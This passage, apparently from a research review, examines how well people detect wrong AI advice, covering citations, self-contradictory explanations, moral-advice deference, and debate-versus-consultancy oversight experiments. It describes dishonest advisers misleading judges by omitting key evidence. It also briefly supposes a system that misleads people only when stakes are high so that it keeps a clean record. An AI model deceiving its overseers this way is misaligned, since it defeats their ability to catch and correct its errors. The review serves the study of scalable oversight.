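Checking sources worked better in the think-aloud study. One person accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board, then looked at the sources and realised that ChatGPT had used the wrong board size. Sources contributed to seven of the 11 correct answers that people gave after ChatGPT had given a wrong one. People also opened links far more often than in the online experiment, perhaps because a researcher was watching.

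Links could do harm if people take them as proof without reading them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of written dermatology cases, physicians relied more on an AI's recommendation when they thought its citations supported it, even when the recommendation was wrong and the sources couldn't have supported it. But doctors who already agreed with a recommendation may have judged its citations more generously, and wrong recommendations were rare. To test this better, the researchers propose randomly pairing right and wrong advice with citations that support it, contradict it or merely cover the same topic.

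### When an answer contradicts itself

One of Theta's wrong answers was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. A contradiction like this gives even readers who know nothing about the subject a reason to look further, although it doesn't show them which part is wrong.

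Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this. People agreed with those answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so readers in this experiment could have rejected every answer with a contradictory explanation without rejecting any right ones.

The 13-point difference may not be entirely due to the contradictions, because the researchers didn't add them at random. They came up naturally in the answers to three questions, which people may have found easier anyway. A stricter test would use the same wrong answer with and without the contradiction. And 70% is still a high adoption rate for answers that contradict themselves. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to detect and highlight contradictions so that readers don't have to find them on their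 own, but this wouldn't help with wrong answers that are consistent.

### Do people weigh the reasons at all?

Two studies of moral advice tested whether people pay attention to an adviser's reasons. Moral dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so these studies can't show whether people detect factual errors.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Before answering, they read advice for or against pushing him, either with or without an argument. ChatGPT had written all of the advice, but half of the participants were told that it came from "a moral advisor", with no name or credentials given.

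| Stated source and form of the advice | Approved of pushing when advised to | Approved when advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |

The advice made a difference of 43 to 59 points. Adding an argument did not reliably increase that difference under either name, although people rated the advice as more plausible when it included one. The researchers suggest that people welcome any way out of a painful choice and justify it to themselves afterwards.

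That may only be true of such dilemmas. Theta's explanations gave people facts they didn't have, such as population figures, whereas everyone facing the trolley problem already knows that the choice is between one life and five. This could be why explanations increased agreement with Theta but arguments didn't increase agreement with moral advice.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. In their first experiment, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o but attributed to either ChatGPT or "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". They rated Shields as more reliable, but the advice influenced them about equally under both names.

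In the second experiment, 490 people asked a chatbot for advice on other problems before it advised them on a dilemma. Some got useful replies to those earlier problems, while others got absurd ones, such as a suggestion to handle lazy teammates with interpretive dance and potted plants. People who got absurd replies rated the chatbot much lower, but its later, sensible advice about the dilemma influenced both groups about equally. As with the warnings about sycophancy, a lower opinion of the chatbot didn't reduce its influence.

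The third experiment varied the reasons given. The 663 participants judged a dilemma on a 100-point scale, read advice to take the selfish option and judged it again. Some of the advice gave good reasons, and some restated the dilemma at similar length. The rest gave ridiculous reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200.

Advice with no reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Advice with good reasons moved them about 10 points (calculated from the published averages), but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had planned the sample to detect a difference of roughly 8 points, so the study could have missed a smaller one. Advice with ridiculous reasons moved people 7 points away from the selfish option, though the researchers hadn't predicted this and advise caution.

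Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and defer to it unless something looks obviously wrong. That would also explain why people were less likely to accept Theta's wrong answers when the explanations contained contradictions, and more likely to when they were consistent. But absurd claims, such as those about sentient laptops, are far easier to spot than the flaws in most bad advice. None of their experiments tested reasons that sound sensible but turn out to be flawed when examined closely.

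## What do the experiments say about people's ability to check capable AI?

Someone who relies on a source that is usually right will sometimes accept a wrong answer from it, and may still do better than someone who trusts only her own judgment. So the people who followed a chatbot's wrong answer in these experiments weren't necessarily careless. A high rate of following wrong advice is evidence of poor checking only if people had good reason to doubt the adviser or an easy way to test its answer.

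### When deferring is reasonable

Take a question with two options. Let q be the chance that you are right and r the chance that your adviser is. If you disagree, exactly one of you is right. As long as your errors are unrelated to the adviser's, the chance that it's you is

q(1 − r) / [q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r]

With q = 0.8 and r = 0.9, the chance that you are right when you disagree with the adviser is about 0.31. Out of 100 such questions, you would disagree on 26 and be right on 8 of those. With r = 0.5, the adviser is no better than a coin toss, and your chance of being right stays at 0.8. As with the nurse and the wound-image classifier, it makes sense to keep your answer only if q is greater than r, unless you know something more about the question.

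The case for deferring to a more accurate adviser is stronger when you both tend to get the same hard questions wrong. Suppose that on 100 yes-or-no questions, you get 20 wrong and the adviser gets 10 wrong. If your errors were unrelated, you would both be wrong on about 2 questions, and you would be right in 8 of your 26 disagreements, or 31%. If you are both wrong on 6 questions instead, you are right in 4 of your 18 disagreements, or 22%.

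Both numbers have to apply to the question at hand. A person who is right 80% of the time overall may be 99% sure of one particular answer, and with r = 0.9 she would be right in 92% of such disagreements. Similarly, a chatbot's accuracy on general knowledge is a poor guide to its accuracy on the colour of a cartoon turtle.

By the formula, deferring was reasonable in some of the experiments with the worst-looking results. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 23 of 24 students accepted a wrong answer from an adviser that had been right four times. Laplace's rule of succession, a common way to estimate reliability from a short record, adds one to the number of right answers and two to the total, so four out of four becomes five out of six, or 83%. The students felt unsure of their own answers, and about half of those answers were wrong, so q was about 0.5 and deferring gave them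 a better chance of being right.

By the same reasoning, many students in the third experiment were not at fault for giving up right answers they had been 95% sure of. Feedback had shown them that two of their confident answers were wrong, so they had reason to put q close to 0.5 again, and an adviser with a perfect record was a better guide than their own judgment.

Of the students who had seen the adviser get all four questions wrong, 61% still accepted its next answer, which the formula doesn't justify. Laplace's rule puts that adviser's reliability at 17%, so even a student who was guessing would be right in 83% of disagreements with it. The adviser had also argued for its four wrong answers, which weakens the defense that a good argument is evidence whatever the adviser's record.

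Marcoccia and colleagues raise the same objection to their own field, writing that it is usually rational to follow AI advice. They chose an unreliable model to rule out sensible delegation as an explanation. This choice only partly rules it out, because whether delegating is sensible depends on what people know, and the participants had little way of knowing how bad the model was. The experiment does show that people greatly overestimated r for this kind of question.

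The formula also leaves out the option of checking the answer. A source's good record is a decent reason not to spend an hour on that, but checking the answers to Shaw and Nave's puzzles took only a few seconds of arithmetic, which a good record is a poor reason to skip.

### Fewer errors, and a smaller share caught

Checking finds fewer errors per hour as the adviser improves. Suppose each check takes five minutes and catches any error. A person will find an error every ten minutes on average if half of the adviser's answers are wrong, but it will take more than four hours to find one if 2% are wrong. Most people would give up long before then.

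A better adviser can therefore lead people to catch a smaller share of its errors and still leave them better off. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Weak adviser | Strong adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 50% | 2% |
| Wrong answers that people adopt | 60% | 90% |
| All cases that end in an adopted error | 30% | 1.8% |
| Errors that people catch | 40% | 10% |

People with the strong adviser adopt about a seventeenth as many errors as people with the weak one, so they are better off with it. But they catch only one in ten of its errors. This low catch rate matters if they start using the adviser for more serious decisions, because total harm rises once the average error does more than about 17 times as much harm. It matters even more if some errors are deliberate, since a system that misled people only when the stakes were high would have an excellent record.

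The experiments support the direction of this example but not its numbers. People who had seen GPT-5 answer four questions correctly then adopted about four in five or more of its wrong answers. But few experiments test advisers that are rarely wrong. Vicente and Matute's made-up diagnostic AI was wrong on a sixth of the samples, which is low for this field, and many advisers were wrong half the time.

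### One adviser or two

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than their supervisors. Some researchers who work on it run experiments in which people's whole task is to check an unreliable adviser. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people judged answers to hard questions about science fiction stories they were not allowed to read. Each question had one right answer and one wrong one, and the advisers had read the stories.

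In what the researchers called consultancy, the judge questioned one adviser, whom they had randomly assigned to defend the right or the wrong answer. In debate, two advisers defended opposite answers and attacked each other's arguments. Advisers could quote short passages, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so that judges could trust them. The judge decided when to stop. All 19 participants worked at New York University during the study, and 12 were undergraduates on its debate team. They took turns as advisers and judges, so the judges knew that an adviser might be defending the wrong answer.

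Judges were right in 74% of the consultancies with human advisers and 84% of the debates (p = 0.04). When a human consultant defended the wrong answer, the judge adopted it 40% of the time. With an even split between right and wrong answers, the overall 74% implies that judges adopted about 88% of the right ones. That gives a discrimination (d′) of about 1.4, far better than the 0.4 for people who talked to GPT-5 in the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues. But the tasks were very different, and these judges had genuine quotations to rely on and could ask as many rounds of questions as they wanted, for a small penalty.

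Some sessions used GPT-4 as the adviser, and judges adopted only 13% of its wrong answers in consultancy. Human consultants misled judges more often, the reverse of the two experiments in which GPT-5 and Claude talked people into more wrong answers than members of the public did. The human advisers here were much stronger than those members of the public, since they had read the story and many were practised debaters. They were experts on the text, though not in a profession. GPT-4 also argued poorly for wrong answers. It gave judges less than half as much new quoted text per round as the human consultants did, and often repeated passages it had already used.

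A wrong expert can evidently be more persuasive than a wrong chatbot. But each of those two rates comes from only about 40 to 50 sessions, the researchers added the AI advisers partway through, and GPT-4 is an old model.

The judges' mistakes show that a lone adviser is hard to check because the adviser can leave out evidence. In 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Every highlighted quotation was real, but the consultant had left out the passage that would have settled the question. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to supply that passage.

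Judges also had trouble knowing when they had been fooled. They scored points according to

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. Someone who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1. The average was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. Judges in consultancies were right three quarters of the time, but they lost so much on confident mistakes and extra rounds that they would have scored better by refusing to take a view.

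Developers commonly train chatbots by having people rate a model's answers, then training the model to earn higher ratings. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of this method. If raters can't tell a well-argued wrong answer from a right one, the training rewards answers for sounding true, even when they are wrong.

### Models as advisers

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of questions with language models as the advisers. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no adviser, 78% in consultancy and 88% in debate. The advisers were all copies of GPT-4-Turbo, with no human adviser for comparison. For each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument and another model picked the most persuasive. A program checked every quotation against the story, and the researchers told judges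 to trust only the verified ones.

These judges were better prepared than most participants in advice experiments. The researchers trained 30 people and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. Judges got no feedback after training. They were somewhat underconfident in debates, but they were right more often when they were more confident. In one version, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions and got 94% of those right. A supervisor could accept the confident judgments and send the rest to someone else.

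The judges did no better when they could question the debaters than when they only read a finished debate. Having an opposing debater seems to have helped them more than being able to ask questions.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive advisers are harder to check. As consultants became more persuasive, judges became less accurate, mainly because persuasiveness helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. In debates, judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, so these results are only indirect evidence about people. Michael and colleagues saw a similar pattern with human judges. When skilled humans replaced GPT-4 as advisers, judges' accuracy fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy and rose from 78% to 84% in debate, but either change could be due to chance.

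### Harder subjects, weaker results

The text of a story can settle a question about it, and nobody has strong feelings about the answer beforehand. In two newer studies, one or both of these conditions don't hold.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical. GPT-4o argued in every session, citing published sources, and again there was no human adviser. Judges answered before and after each session, so the study shows how often GPT-4o changed their minds.

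Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Judges who had been right gave in to a wrong consultant 51% of the time, while those who had been wrong accepted a right consultant's correction 75% of the time. These rates give a discrimination (d′) of about 0.6, less than half that of Michael and colleagues' judges with human consultants. Judges with mainstream views gave up right answers more often than the sceptics did (61% against 39%).

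Judges' confidence was again a problem in consultancy. The researchers measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, compared with 0.25 for someone who always said 50%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, was limited to about 100 words of argument per turn. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates (p = .028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancies.

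The 16-point gain is less impressive than it looks. Each question had two options, so guessing would average 50%. The debate group started well below that, probably in part by bad luck, and a group like that tends to improve on a second attempt anyway. Based on the percentages, about 90 people probably judged debates and 80 judged consultancies. With groups that small, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and the 9-point lead over consultancy has a margin of error of about 15 points.

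| Study | Adviser | Before or without advice | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Human debaters who had read the story | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61% (consultancy), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

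Debate beats consultancy by 9 or 10 points except in the sessions with GPT-4. It is more worrying that consultancy, in which a single adviser is wrong half the time, helped people a good deal with the stories but not at all with COVID-19 or obscure technology. The newer advisers were stronger models, which may have made their wrong answers more convincing. The lack of a text that settles the answer probably matters too. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right.

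Debate doesn't reliably help people even on reading questions. Carro and colleagues cite two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues in which debates of one or two turns didn't help.

### What reviewers at work would have

Someone whose job is to check an AI system's work has advantages over a student chatting for five minutes. The judges in these studies differed greatly in accuracy, which suggests that training and selection help. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, each judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. More time would also help. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after a single round, and an employer could require more than one.

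Reviewers can also repeat a check or use several kinds of check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the person as a verifier who may carry out a check incorrectly, and bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person gets the check wrong. If these rates were, hypothetically, 10% and 20%, at most 30% of false claims would pass one round, and under 3% would pass three. But the three-round figure assumes that failures in different rounds are unrelated, and someone who misunderstands a subject will tend to make the same mistake each time.

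Second opinions are the best tested of these advantages, but they improve accuracy only modestly. When Carro and colleagues combined the judgments of people who had read a debate, a majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time. Individuals in the same data were right about 61% of the time after the debate, so voting itself added between one and four points. This is roughly the gain to expect, since three independent people who are each right 61% of the time would produce a correct majority about 66% of the time. The gain looks like almost 20 points in the paper because Carro and colleagues compare the votes with accuracy before the debate.

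Discussion did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. An organisation that wants second opinions should collect them before the reviewers talk to each other.

### What would make their job harder

In the story experiments, the adviser's only advantage was having read the text. A capable AI system may also reason better than its reviewer, or draw on information that it can't support with a quotation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues, who compared oversight methods in four games, including one about finding hidden flaws in code. Debate did best when the methods were compared at the same gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised system, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

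Reviewers may also never learn which answers were wrong, and people needed that feedback to lose trust in a bad chatbot. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or career advice can take years to appear and have many possible causes, and that some historical and political questions never get a definite answer.

The biggest difference may be that a good system is seldom wrong, while the consultants in these experiments defended the wrong answer half the time by design. That design gives judges an unusually strong reason to be suspicious, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions that some researchers object to using it as a benchmark.

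The judges who questioned human consultants rejected 60% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones. If reviewers did as well with an adviser that was wrong only 2% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers they would catch 12 of the 20 wrong ones but also reject about 118 right ones. Only 9% of their rejections would be correct. If their decisions were final, 87% of the outcomes would be right, compared with 98% if they accepted every answer without reading it.

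Reviewers with these error rates can still be useful if one objection isn't enough to overrule the system. Requiring two independent reviewers to object would correct about 7 errors and introduce 14. Requiring three would correct about 4 and introduce fewer than 2, a small net improvement, but 16 of the 20 errors would remain. It would be better to use the first reviewer's 130 objections to choose which answers get a slower, more decisive check, such as running the code or repeating the measurement.

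All of this assumes that reviewers stay as alert when errors are rare as the judges were when half the advice was wrong. None of these consultancy and debate experiments tests this assumption, and testing it would be expensive. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes each, so a judge whose adviser was wrong 2% of the time would work for about nine hours, on average, per error.
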